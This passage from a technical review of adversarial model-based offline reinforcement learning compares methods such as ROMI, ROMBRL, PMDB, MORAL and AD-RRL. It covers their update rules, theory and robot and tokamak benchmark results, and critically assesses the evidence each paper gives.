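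The selected settings give reason to doubt how much of the gain comes from controlled pessimism. The best ξ was 0.01, the smallest value tried, on all four Walker2d datasets and on HalfCheetah's random dataset. These five datasets account for about 85 of the 149 points, including the largest gain, on Walker2d's medium-expert data. Walker2d seems to need little pessimism of this kind, as RAMBO's ablation also suggested, so ROMI's advantage there may come from something else in its training.

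ROMI beat RAMBO on all nine NeoRL datasets, with a total score of 472.2 to RAMBO's 382.8. It also beat RAMBO on five of the six AntMaze tasks. ROMI's AntMaze scores add up to 190.9, although the paper gives the total as 186.5, and RAMBO's add up to 94.6. Even so, ROMI succeeded in only 6.4 per cent of attempts on one of the two large-maze tasks, and neither method ever reached the goal on the other.

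### Tests of the reweighting and of ξ

To test the reweighting, Qiao and colleagues trained the model directly on the pessimistic value loss. On the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper, this version made larger prediction errors throughout the rollouts and learned worse policies than the full method. The test shows that matching values alone isn't enough, but not that learned weights are better than simply adding the value loss to the ordinary likelihood loss. Qiao and colleagues also don't report a version with equal weights and no value loss, which would have measured the contribution of pessimism, much as setting λ to 0 did for RAMBO.

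ROMI was trained with ξ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2d to test its stability. Neither the critic's values nor the gradients diverged, even at 10. On HalfCheetah, the values fell clearly but gradually as ξ increased over this thousandfold range, whereas RAMBO went from almost no effect to divergence within a tenfold range of λ. ξ is therefore easier to adjust than λ on that dataset.

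This stability is partly due to the limits on the weights, because once they approach 0.5 and 2, a larger ξ can change the model only slightly. The tests also omitted Hopper, the robot on which RAMBO's gradients exploded at the lower weight of 0.05. Lower critic values also don't prove that the policy has stopped exploiting the model. Showing that would require comparing the values with the policy's real returns.

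### Computation and the choice of ξ

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the two-level update takes extra computation. An average round took 29.2 seconds, about 26 per cent longer than RAMBO's 23.1 seconds. Memory use was nearly the same.

MICRO reaches a related target with less computation. Liu and colleagues leave the model fixed after initial training and subtract a penalty from the critic's target for each simulated transition. The penalty is a tuned multiple of the difference between the value of a sampled next state and the lowest value among the ensemble's predicted next states. It also applies to actions that aren't in the dataset, because the ensemble can make predictions for any action. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting it is equivalent to penalizing the reward. Training took about 13 hours on average, compared with 36 for RAMBO. They also report that MICRO was significantly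 more robust than RAMBO when they changed the simulator's gravity and friction after training. Qiao and colleagues didn't test ROMI on changed environments.

The other limitation they name is that the user must fix ξ before training, whereas some offline methods let the user adjust the degree of pessimism when running the finished policy. Although ξ changes the critic's values predictably, an offline user still has to choose ξ. The best setting varied between 0.01 and 1 across the D4RL robot datasets, and Qiao and colleagues found it by comparing benchmark scores, which an offline user can't do.

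## ROMBRL: the policy as leader, the adversarial model as follower

Chen and colleagues posted ROMBRL in 2025 and published it at ICML in 2026. The policy is the leader, and the follower is a model that lowers the policy's value. ROMBRL limits how far the model may depart from the data on average, much as Uehara and Sun do, and adjusts a multiplier during training to enforce that limit.

Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the model's, and Ĵ(θ, φ) the value of the policy in the model. Let K(φ) be the KL divergence between the maximum-likelihood model's predictions and those of model φ, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs. ROMBRL's maximin problem is to

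maximize over θ the smallest Ĵ(θ, φ) among the models with K(φ) ≤ ε.

Chen and colleagues object that in RAMBO's alternating updates each player treats the other as part of the environment, even though the worst model depends on the policy. For example, a model in which hops fail is the worst case for a robot that hops but harmless to one that only steps. They argue that alternating updates may therefore be unstable, and that they lack a formal convergence guarantee. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* did find exploding gradients in RAMBO, but attributes them to the fixed adversarial weight and the model gradient rather than to the alternation.

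### Three update rules

Chen and colleagues compare three rules, all based on the function

L(θ, φ, η) = Ĵ(θ, φ) + η( K(φ) − ε ),

where η is the constraint multiplier. (They write it λ, but it acts in the opposite direction to RAMBO's adversarial weight, because a larger η keeps the model closer to the data.) In every rule the model takes gradient steps that lower L.

1. With alternating gradients, η is fixed and the policy follows ∇_θĴ. This is essentially RAMBO's rule.
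2. With Stackelberg gradients, η is still fixed, but the policy follows ∇_θĴ − (∇²_φθL)ᵀ(∇²_φL)⁻¹∇_φĴ.
3. With constrained Stackelberg gradients, η rises while K(φ) exceeds ε and falls towards zero while K(φ) is below it. The policy follows ∇_θĴ − (∇²_φθL)ᵀH∇_φĴ.

The second-order correction in rule 2 is the implicit term that Rajeswaran and colleagues left out of PAL, which accounts for the model's response to a change in the policy. In rule 3, the matrix H also accounts for the shift in the multiplier:

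H = A⁻¹ + ηA⁻¹BS⁻¹BᵀA⁻¹, with S = K(φ) − ε − ηBᵀA⁻¹B,

where A is ∇²_φL and B is ∇_φK. ROMBRL uses rule 3. The model should learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy, so that the policy always faces something close to the worst model.

### A two-variable example

Suppose the policy has a single parameter x, the robot's walking speed, and the model has a single parameter y, with

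Ĵ(x, y) = 4x − x² + xy and K(y) = y² ≤ 1.

The maximum-likelihood model is y = 0, and a lower y makes speed less rewarding. The worst permitted model for any positive speed is y = −1, so the worst-case value is 3x − x². It is highest at x = 1.5, where it equals 2.25.

At x = 1 and y = 0, with η fixed at 0.75, the policy's gradient under alternating updates is 4 − 2x + y = 2. The correction is the product of three numbers: the cross-derivative, which is 1, the inverse of the model's second derivative, 1/(2η) = 1/1.5, and the slope of Ĵ in y, which is x = 1. Subtracting this product, 0.67, leaves a gradient of 1.33. The robot still speeds up, but by a third less, because the model will become more harmful in response to a higher speed.

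The table shows the speed at which each rule settles, followed by the worst-case value at that speed.

| Fixed multiplier η | Alternating gradients | Stackelberg gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 (2.00) | 0.67 (1.56) |
| 0.75 | 1.50 (2.25) | 1.20 (2.16) |
| 3 | 1.85 (2.13) | 1.71 (2.20) |

With η = 0.75, alternating updates find the best speed and the correction makes the result worse. In this game, the correction has the same effect as halving the multiplier, which makes the adversary twice as strong. With a fixed multiplier, the model moves further from the data as the speed rises, and at speeds above 1.5 it would exceed the limit of 1. Rule 2 makes the policy slow down to avoid a response that the original problem forbids. The correction helps only when the multiplier is so large that the adversary is too weak.

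Rule 3 removes this distortion. The multiplier settles at 0.75 without anyone choosing it, and the robot settles at a speed of 1.5. The correction is zero at that point.

The same holds in general, although Chen and colleagues don't mention it. At the exact worst model on the boundary of the uncertainty set, ∇_φĴ = −η∇_φK. If the policy changes slightly, the worst model moves along the boundary, where K stays equal to ε, so Ĵ doesn't change to first order as a result of this movement. The formula gives the same result, since H∇_φK is zero when K = ε. The policy's full gradient is therefore ∇_θĴ, the gradient that alternating updates use. This is a form of the envelope theorem from economics, and it assumes that the worst model is unique and changes smoothly with the policy.

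The objection to alternating updates is therefore weaker than it appears. The worst model depends on the policy, but when the policy is trained against the exact worst model, its next step can be calculated without accounting for that dependence. RAMBO's more serious problems are that its weight is fixed and that its model usually isn't the worst one. The correction in rule 3 can help when the model is at the limit but hasn't yet reached the worst point there, by estimating how the policy's gradient will change once the model reaches that point.

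### Local convergence

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) notes that most earlier theory of learning in games concerned players who move simultaneously. For rule 2, Chen and colleagues can cite the theorem by Fiez and colleagues, which gives convergence with probability 1 to a local Stackelberg equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, the policy can't gain from a small change once the model makes its best nearby response.

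The theorem doesn't specify how close to the equilibrium training must start, and an offline user can't check whether the starting networks are close enough. Networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU also violate the theorem's smoothness condition.

The other conditions don't match the algorithm either. The learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whereas ROMBRL's published pseudocode uses constant rates. The gradient estimates must be unbiased, but ROMBRL inverts a matrix estimated from samples, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. Rule 3 also adds a constraint, for which Chen and colleagues rely on separate results about constrained reinforcement learning that guarantee a nearly optimal solution if the model network is flexible enough.

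Even if every condition held, the policy could still exploit the model. As with RAMBO, when a fall is far from what the model predicts, small changes to the prediction may not reveal it. A model that omits the fall can therefore be a local worst case, but ROMBRL's performance guarantee requires the worst model in the whole set.

### Making the correction affordable

In principle, the correction needs the huge matrix of second derivatives that PAL avoids by leaving out the implicit term. Chen and colleagues combine two techniques to avoid building or inverting this matrix.

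The first replaces second derivatives of the model's log-probabilities with products of first derivatives. The estimated matrix is then a multiple of the identity, cI, plus a few products such as UVᵀ, where U and V have one row per model parameter but only one column per sampled rollout or transition. The second technique, the Woodbury identity, inverts a matrix of this form cheaply. For a single product, it says that

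(cI + UVᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/c)[ I − U(cI + VᵀU)⁻¹Vᵀ ].

The matrix to invert on the right-hand side of the identity has one row per sample, so with 100 samples it is 100 by 100, whatever the size of the network. ROMBRL's estimate contains three products, so the algorithm applies the identity three times. It computes only the inverse's product with particular vectors, never the full inverse. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of at least its square.

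The first technique is an approximation, unlike the Woodbury identity, which is exact. Chen and colleagues argue in an appendix that the approximation error depends only on immediate rewards and is therefore negligible when most rewards are zero. But their derivation moves the expected later reward outside an average over next states, even though that reward depends on the next state. The error may therefore be large even with sparse rewards, and the walking robots earn rewards at every step, so ROMBRL's correction is an estimate of unknown accuracy.

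The gradient mask lets ROMBRL use less simulated data by reusing each batch. Rollouts go out of date as soon as the policy or model changes, so the simplest version of the algorithm would generate a new batch for every update. ROMBRL instead makes several updates on each batch, and the mask drops samples for which an update has already gone far enough. PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, does the same. Suppose an action turned out better than expected, and the updated policy now chooses it 30 per cent more often than when the batch was generated. If the clipping limit is 20 per cent, the mask excludes that action from further policy updates on the batch.

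The model has a similar mask, with simulated outcomes in place of actions, but its sign seems to be wrong as printed. The definition keeps the policy's sign convention, so it stops updates when a good outcome has become much more likely. The adversarial model is updated to make good outcomes less likely, and the printed mask would never stop those updates. The released code may handle this correctly, since the fix is to reverse one sign.

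With these techniques, a ROMBRL training epoch took 31.85 milliseconds on a single V100 graphics processor. This was about 13 per cent longer than RAMBO (28.12 milliseconds) and 77 per cent longer than MOBILE (17.97 milliseconds), which keeps its model fixed. All three used about 1.6 gigabytes of memory.

### How large the uncertainty set must be

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about exact solutions of the maximin problem, with rewards between 0 and 1. Theorem 3.1 bounds the performance gap. If the real environment is in the uncertainty set with probability at least 1 − δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for any comparison policy π,

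J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π)/(1 − γ)² × √( 4ε + c₀( √(q/n) + q/n ) ), with q = ln(2|Φ|/δ).

Here C(π) is the coverage coefficient, n the number of recorded transitions, |Φ| the number of models in the uncertainty set and c₀ a constant. The proof has the same structure as Uehara and Sun's, but its sampling error shrinks with the fourth root of n instead of the square root, which is slower. For a million transitions, γ = 0.99, q = 20 and all constants equal to 1, the sampling error term in the bound is about 670, compared with about 45 at Uehara and Sun's rate. No policy can be worth more than 100, so neither figure is useful. The slower rate comes from crudely bounding the variance of a squared total variation distance by 1. Bounding the variance by the average of that squared distance would restore the faster rate.

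The other two theorems state how large ε must be for the set to contain the real environment. Theorem 3.2 covers tabular problems, where states and actions come from a finite list. Let D be the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, K₀ the number of possible outcomes of each pair and N_max the largest number of records for any one pair. The theorem sets

ε = (D/n) ln( 5.86K₀(3.20N_max/K₀)^(K₀/2) D/δ ).

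It requires K₀ to be at least 3 and not too large relative to the number of records for each pair. With 100 pairs, 10,000 records of each, ten outcomes and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0052. With γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage, even this small limit adds about 1,440 to the bound on the performance gap.

Theorem 3.3 covers continuous states when both the model and the real environment follow normal distributions with independent dimensions. The required ε is of order

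(Dd²/n) ln(Dd/δ),

where d is the number of state dimensions. The result holds only as the number of records of every distinct pair grows without limit. In a robot dataset, an exact combination of joint angles, velocities and torques almost never occurs twice, so D is about equal to n and each pair has one record. The proof estimates a separate mean and variance for each pair, and one record gives a variance of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A neural network avoids this by sharing information between similar pairs, but the theorem doesn't analyse that. MuJoCo's deterministic physics doesn't fit the assumption of normal distributions either.

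In the experiments, Chen and colleagues set ε to 10 on every task instead of deriving it from the theorems. The proof bounds the average squared total variation distance on the recorded data by 4ε, but this distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information when ε is above 0.25. With ε = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the performance gap is over 63,000, however much data there is. In HalfCheetah, where the model predicts 17 state variables and a reward, the adversary can use this ε to shift all 18 means by about one predicted standard deviation on every recorded transition. ROMBRL's theory thus explains what a small, well-chosen uncertainty set would guarantee, but the experiments use a large one.

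### Robots with noise added to their movements

Chen and colleagues trained ROMBRL on the 12 D4RL robot datasets and tested the policies in simulators with added random noise. For each component of the state, the noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent of that component's change in the step. If a joint turns by 0.1 radians, the noise is typically about 0.005 radians. Chen and colleagues call this measurement noise, but also describe it as noise in the transitions. The difference matters because measurement noise affects only what the policy observes, while transition noise moves the robot, and its effects can accumulate.

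The baselines were CQL, COMBO, MOBILE, RAMBO and four model-free methods. Of these four, EDAC uses an ensemble of critics, while RORL, TRACER and RFQI aim at robustness. ROMBRL ranked first on seven of the 12 datasets, second on four and third on Walker2d's medium dataset, where it scored 79.4 and RAMBO scored 13.7. Its average normalised score was 77.7, compared with 70.7 for MOBILE, 62.3 for RORL, 60.7 for CQL, 55.8 for RAMBO, 44.1 for TRACER and 30.9 for RFQI.

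The next table leaves out the random datasets and compares average scores over the other nine with and without noise.

| Method | Without noise | With 5% noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | −0.6% |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 11.1% |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | 12.1% |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 3.6% |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | 19.1% |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 20.2% |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | 26.6% |

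The drops for the baselines are hard to interpret. Their scores without noise come from a public code repository, OfflineRL-Kit, while Chen and colleagues produced the scores with noise themselves. The drops therefore include any effect of differences between the repository's training runs and theirs, as well as the effect of noise. Several baselines also varied widely between runs. For example, on Hopper's medium-expert data, MOBILE averaged 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5, as would happen if one run in three had failed completely.

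A further test with 10 per cent noise adds to the doubt. On each of the four Hopper datasets, Chen and colleagues retested ROMBRL and whichever baseline had scored best with 5 per cent noise. Doubling the noise lowered the baselines' total score only from 340.8 to 334.8, and one of them, RORL, improved. These baselines had done well under noise, so they may be unusually tolerant of it. But if 5 per cent noise lowers most methods' scores by between a tenth and a quarter, one would expect doubling it to lower even the best baselines' scores by more than 2 per cent. Testing the same trained policies with and without noise would settle the question.

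The scores under noise are more convincing than the drops, since Chen and colleagues ran every method. They also used one ε for all tasks, whereas the main results of RAMBO and ROMI depend on settings tuned for each dataset in the simulator. The baselines used the repository's recommended settings, which may not be best for a noisy environment. Chen and colleagues list three random seeds in the table captions but state in an appendix that all results use five.

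Chen and colleagues report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, and treat a value of 2 or more as statistically significant. But Cohen's d measures the size of an effect, and whether that effect is significant also depends on the number of seeds. At the usual 5 per cent level, a value of 2 falls just short of significance with three seeds per method but is significant with five. The lead over MOBILE on the robots, with a d of 4.1, is significant either way.

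### Tolerance of noise and model exploitation

The noise tests measure robustness to a disturbed environment rather than to errors in the learned model. Robustness to disturbances is largely what Chen and colleagues set out to improve. In their summary for general readers, they describe policies that look strong in training but fail when sensors are noisy or the environment changes.

The tests are weaker evidence about model exploitation. A policy must work in the real simulator to score well under noise, so a high score rules out severe exploitation. But if a baseline does well without noise and badly with it, the drop shows poor balance rather than exploitation.

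The scores without noise are therefore more relevant to model exploitation, and ROMBRL doesn't lead on them. MOBILE, which uses a reward penalty, scored about 3 points higher, although this comparison also relies on the repository's results. Chen and colleagues consider a slightly lower score without noise an expected trade-off of optimising for the worst case. They don't compare the policies' values in the model with their real returns.

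The noise, which the paper calls adversarial, is also mild in that it is random, averages out to zero and doesn't respond to the policy. A worn joint or a slippery floor would instead push the robot in the same direction at every step. Pinto and colleagues' tests with changed mass and friction, and MICRO's tests with changed gravity, come closer to such conditions.

### Tokamak control

The second set of experiments concerned a tokamak, a device that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. In each of three tasks, the policy had to make one measured quantity follow a target over time: the plasma's rotation, its electron density, or β_N, a normalised ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure that roughly indicates economic efficiency.

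The tokamak policies were tested only in a simulator, an ensemble of recurrent neural networks that an earlier group had trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded control sequences in this ensemble to generate 111,305 transitions for offline learning. The policy received 23 state variables and the current target, and controlled five inputs, including heating power and torque. The other controls followed the recordings. The targets came from nine real experiments that weren't in the training data and lasted 251 steps on average. Unlike in the robot tasks, the learner was given the reward function.

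The next table gives the total squared tracking error under added noise, so lower is better. BAMCTS is a model-based method by some of the same researchers.

| Method | β_N | Density | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 70.9 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 47.1 |
| CQL | 78.4 | 87.3 | 39.2 | 68.3 |
| COMBO | 84.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| EDAC | 63.4 | 112.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| MOBILE | 133.9 | 75.0 | 257.6 | 155.5 |
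| BAMCTS | 111.3 | 79.6 | 305.6 | 165.5 |
| RAMBO | 121.1 | 81.3 | 300.3 | 167.6 |

These tasks complement the robot tasks because the environment is random even without added noise. Chen and colleagues also gave every method its settings from Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, whose data they considered most similar, rather than tuning on these tasks. This is closer to real offline use, but it may have put RAMBO at a disadvantage because it does poorly on that dataset.

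Most of ROMBRL's lead over the other model-based methods comes from the rotation task, where RAMBO's error had a standard deviation of 260.5 across runs. Chen and colleagues say that Cohen's d confirms a significant improvement over every baseline, but the value for RAMBO is 1.9, below their own threshold. They don't report results without the added noise, so the experiment can't show whether the other methods failed because of the noise, because they exploited their models, or because their settings were unsuitable.

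### Tests of the update rule and of ε

Chen and colleagues compared the three update rules on Walker2d's medium dataset. Alternating gradients gave the lowest return, Stackelberg gradients with a fixed multiplier did only slightly better, and the constrained version did much better than both. They conclude that the policy has to anticipate how both the model and the constraint will respond.

The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the third rule also adapts the multiplier. In the two-variable example, adapting the multiplier was enough to find the best policy, and the correction was zero at the solution. The large gain on Walker2d could come mostly from a well-adjusted multiplier, which would support the criticism of RAMBO's fixed weight more than the criticism of alternating updates. Running alternating gradients with an adaptive multiplier would distinguish the two explanations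 and show whether the second derivatives are worth computing.

Two other tests used Hopper's medium-replay dataset. In the first, Chen and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 50 and the noise from 5 to 20 per cent. A small ε was sufficient at 5 per cent noise. At 20 per cent, an ε of 1 gave worse results, but raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. This is the most direct evidence that a stronger adversary makes the policy more tolerant of disturbances, although it comes from a single dataset. To choose ε, a user therefore has to guess how disturbed the environment will be, since it may not be possible to tell from the recorded data.

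In the second test, the score was high when the policy's learning rate was a hundredth of the model's, but fell to about 3 when both rates were 0.01. This agrees with the theory's requirement that the leader learn more slowly than the follower, though 0.01 may be too high for the policy whatever the model's rate.

None of these tests removes the adversary entirely, whereas Rigter and colleagues did so in RAMBO by setting λ to 0. Even with the weakest adversary tested, the policy tolerated the 5 per cent noise used in the main experiments, so a policy trained without an adversary, in the fixed maximum-likelihood model with the same short rollouts and gradient masks, might also have tolerated it.

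## Other adversaries: choosing models, steering trajectories, perturbing inputs

RAMBO, ARMOR, ROMI and ROMBRL train the model to make its predictions worse for the policy. Other methods leave the fitted model unchanged and use an adversary that chooses which of several models generates the next state, pushes simulated trajectories towards low returns, or worsens predictions while a finished policy is running. Another method perturbs the model's inputs during training, which is meant to make the model more accurate rather than more pessimistic.

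### Choosing among trained models

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, let the adversary choose from a random sample of models at every simulated step. Their method, PMDB, starts from a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models. In the experiments, the belief gives equal probability to each network in an ensemble fitted to the data. For each simulated state and action, the algorithm does the following:

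1. It draws N models from the belief.
2. It calculates the critic's average value for the next state under each of them.
3. It generates the next state from the model with the k-th lowest average.

The policy's value in this game therefore satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ k-th lowest of the N averages of Q(s′, a′) ],

where the expectation is over the random samples of models.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of a lurch's outcome at 20, 50, 60, 70 and 80, an average of 56, and all five estimate the value of a familiar gait at 50. The algorithm draws from these networks five times, with replacement.

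| Rank k | Chance of using the most pessimistic network | Value of the lurch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30.7 |
| 2 | 26% | 46.4 |
| 3 | 6% | 58.8 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 68.2 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 75.8 |

The policy keeps the familiar gait at ranks 1 and 2 and lurches from rank 3 upwards. Even rank 1 is milder than the worst case of 20, because five draws miss the most pessimistic network about a third of the time. Sample size also matters, and with ten draws and rank 2, the settings that Guo and colleagues use, the lurch has a value of 31.8.

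Guo and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the value rises with k and falls with N, and that the game is equivalent to planning in a weighted mixture of the models. If F is the share of the belief placed on models whose value is no higher than a given model's, the game multiplies that model's weight by a factor proportional to F^(k−1)(1 − F)^(N−k). This factor is largest where F equals (k − 1)/(N − 1), so with N = 10 and k = 2 the mixture favours models around the 11th percentile of value. With N = k = 1, the method reduces to ordinary training on the ensemble's average. If N grows while (k − 1)/(N − 1) stays fixed, the mixture narrows to a single percentile.

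The adversary draws a new sample at each step, so its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. This makes the uncertainty rectangular, which allows dynamic programming. But the low rank applies at every step, so pessimism can build up over a long rollout.

Like MOBILE's penalty, the ranking ignores disagreements that don't affect value. It also can't protect the policy from an error that all the networks share, because the adversary can only choose among them. None of the paper's five theorems bounds the policy's real value, so the claim to protect against exploitation depends on whether the belief gives enough weight to models at least as bad as reality. A reward penalty based on ensemble disagreement has the same weakness.

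### Tests of PMDB and MORAL

Guo and colleagues tested PMDB on 18 D4RL datasets, six for each of the three robots, with the same settings throughout. Its average score was 88.2, compared with 85.2 for the model-free method EDAC, 73.7 for CQL and 65.1 for MOReL. They took the other methods' scores from the EDAC paper, in which EDAC was tuned separately for each task. PMDB scored higher on average without such tuning.

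They also compared the policies' scores in the game with their real scores, which tests model exploitation more directly. The next table shows results for the three medium datasets with N = 10. Each cell gives the real score, then the score in the game.

| Rank k | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.2 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 33.3 | 70.7 / 63.1 |
| 2 | 106.8 / 105.2 | 94.2 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 67.3 |
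| 3 | 90.8 / 106.6 | 105.1 / 82.5 | 77.3 / 70.1 |

In eight of the nine cases, the score in the game was lower than the real score, as it should be with a pessimistic model. The exception is Hopper at rank 3, where the real score fell to 90.8, with a standard deviation of 17.5, while the score in the game rose slightly, which is consistent with model exploitation. The same rank was the best of the three for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so the right amount of pessimism again depends on the robot. An offline user would see only the game scores, which rose with k on all three robots, and could not tell from them that the real score had fallen on Hopper.

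The HalfCheetah policy also scored 75.6, well above the 45.0 of the best trajectory in its dataset. During training, the networks' disagreement along the policy's path first fell sharply and then slowly rose. Guo and colleagues infer that the policy first moved towards familiar states and later left them, relying on the models to generalise.

MORAL, the method in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, makes nearly the same selection from a much larger ensemble. It trains 100 networks, generates ten candidate next states at each step and continues from the one with the second-lowest value. Simulated trajectories run until they reach a terminal state, so the user doesn't have to choose a rollout length.

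MORAL also subtracts a reward penalty equal to half of MOPO's uncertainty estimate, which is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. According to the paper, adversarial selection isn't viable offline without some such correction for model error. MORAL's high scores are therefore evidence for combining an adversary with a penalty rather than for the adversary alone. The paper's convergence theorem shows that repeated updates converge to the value of a fixed policy, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that training the policy converges.

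Over 15 D4RL datasets and 12 random seeds, MORAL averaged 86.3 and PMDB 83.5. The paper reports evaluating PMDB with the public code. But the PMDB scores that Guo and colleagues originally published for these datasets average 86.1, almost the same as MORAL's. The largest discrepancy is on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where PMDB scored 108.5 in its own paper and 95.4 in the comparison. Five of the other PMDB scores match the original ones, including their standard deviations, so they may not come from new runs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that the larger ensemble and the penalty improve on PMDB.

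### Conditional value at risk

An adversary can also act on whole trajectories. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train a policy to do well in its worst runs instead of on average. Their method, AD-RRL, uses an objective from finance.

Let Z be the return of a run and α a fraction such as 0.2. The value at risk is the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return within that worst fraction.

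Suppose a fast gait returns 90 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the tenth, when the robot falls. A slow gait always returns 75. The fast gait has the higher average, 82. But the worst fifth of its runs are half falls and half good runs, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 50, and the slow gait is better by this measure.

CVaR is also the solution to a worst-case problem. An adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory τ by a weight w(τ), and

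CVaR_α(Z) = the smallest E[ w(τ)Z(τ) ] with 0 ≤ w(τ) ≤ 1/α and E[w(τ)] = 1.

In the example, the adversary can multiply the chance of a fall by up to 5, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. The average return is then 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50, as before. Maximising CVaR is therefore a maximin problem over the distributions that such an adversary can produce. This adversary has one budget for the whole trajectory, whereas PMDB's adversary makes a new choice at every step.

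Unlike the usual maximin objective, CVaR guards against bad luck even when the model is exact, but it protects against fewer model errors. Multiplying a fall's probability by 5 leaves it at zero if the model puts it at zero, and raises one in a million to only five in a million. CVaR therefore helps when the model underestimates a danger by a moderate factor, but not when the model omits the danger. The adversary in Uehara and Sun's maximin problem can add a fall that appears nowhere in the data, if the model class permits it.

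### Steering a diffusion model

AD-RRL generates trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps. The model produces a whole trajectory segment at once instead of feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Foffano and colleagues build on PolyGRAD, an earlier method of this kind.

Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with a mean μ and a covariance Σ. The adversary shifts the mean to

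μ − cΣg, with c = √( 2 ln(1/α) / (K gᵀΣg) ),

where K is the number of denoising steps and g is the gradient of the trajectory's predicted return. A second network learns to predict that return. The adversary alters only the states, while PolyGRAD's own guidance keeps the actions consistent with the policy. A smaller α allows a larger shift.

This choice of c limits the average logarithm of the trajectories' weights to ln(1/α), which limits the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered trajectories. It doesn't in general keep every trajectory's weight at or below 1/α, as CVaR requires and as Foffano and colleagues state. With a single denoising step and α = 0.1, for example, the mean shifts by 2.15 standard deviations. The weight is exactly 10 at the new mean, but about 85 one standard deviation further on. AD-RRL therefore approximates a closely related worst-case problem rather than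 CVaR itself.

The agent learns online. In each round it runs the policy in the simulator, updates the diffusion model and the return predictor, generates adversarial trajectories from recorded starting states, and trains the policy on them. As in other online methods, new data can correct errors that the policy exploits.

The most useful comparison is with PolyGRAD, which has no adversary. The table gives average returns and standard errors in the unchanged simulator after 1.5 million steps.

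| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 |
| Reacher | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |

Only the gain on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Still, the adversary doesn't appear to reduce performance much in normal conditions.

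Foffano and colleagues then varied physical properties after training, such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength, depending on the task. AD-RRL's returns generally matched or exceeded those of the other methods, including PolyGRAD and several methods designed for robustness, but still fell under extreme changes in some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the adversary generates difficult trajectories that remain plausible under the training physics, so it rarely produces the trajectories an extreme change would cause. The limit on the weights would also make such trajectories rare.

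These experiments test robustness to a changed environment. Foffano and colleagues don't compare returns in the model with real returns, so the results provide little evidence about whether steering prevents model exploitation.

### Adversarial rollouts at decision time

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds an adversary only after training, when the policy is in use. Before each action, the algorithm simulates plans in the learned model, starting from the policy's suggestions. After every simulated step, the adversary moves the predicted state, up to a fixed distance, in the direction that most lowers the critic's value, and the planner favours actions that still do well. As in MOReL, a rollout stops where the ensemble disagrees too much. On Hopper and Reacher, the method reduced the loss of return when properties such as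 torso mass, friction and joint damping changed. Often the adversary accounted for the whole improvement, but on Reacher planning without it already helped considerably. Without the disagreement cut-off, the method did worse than the original policy in a test on Reacher, which Herremans and colleagues regard as a sign of model exploitation. The adversary alone evidently didn't prevent this. The method also has no formal guarantee for rollouts longer than one step, because the adversary lowers the ordinary value of the next state rather than its value under further attacks. Each decision on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds with 20-step rollouts, though the chosen settings use 40 steps.

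### Perturbing the model's inputs

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary whose objective does not involve rewards. A fixed image encoder converts each camera image into a latent state, a set of numbers that summarises the image. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Given an image of the goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal's latent state.

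Gradient descent on the actions, through the model, can find such a sequence quickly, but it can also exploit the model's errors, just as policy training does. The cross-entropy method is slower. Here it tests 300 sampled plans in each of 30 rounds and concentrates the sampling around the best ones.

To make the model safer for gradient descent, Parthasarathy and colleagues continue training a model called DINO-WM on perturbed inputs. If f is the model, z a recorded latent state, a the action and z′ the recorded next latent state, the objective is to

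minimize over f the average of [ the largest ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² over permitted δ_z and δ_a ].

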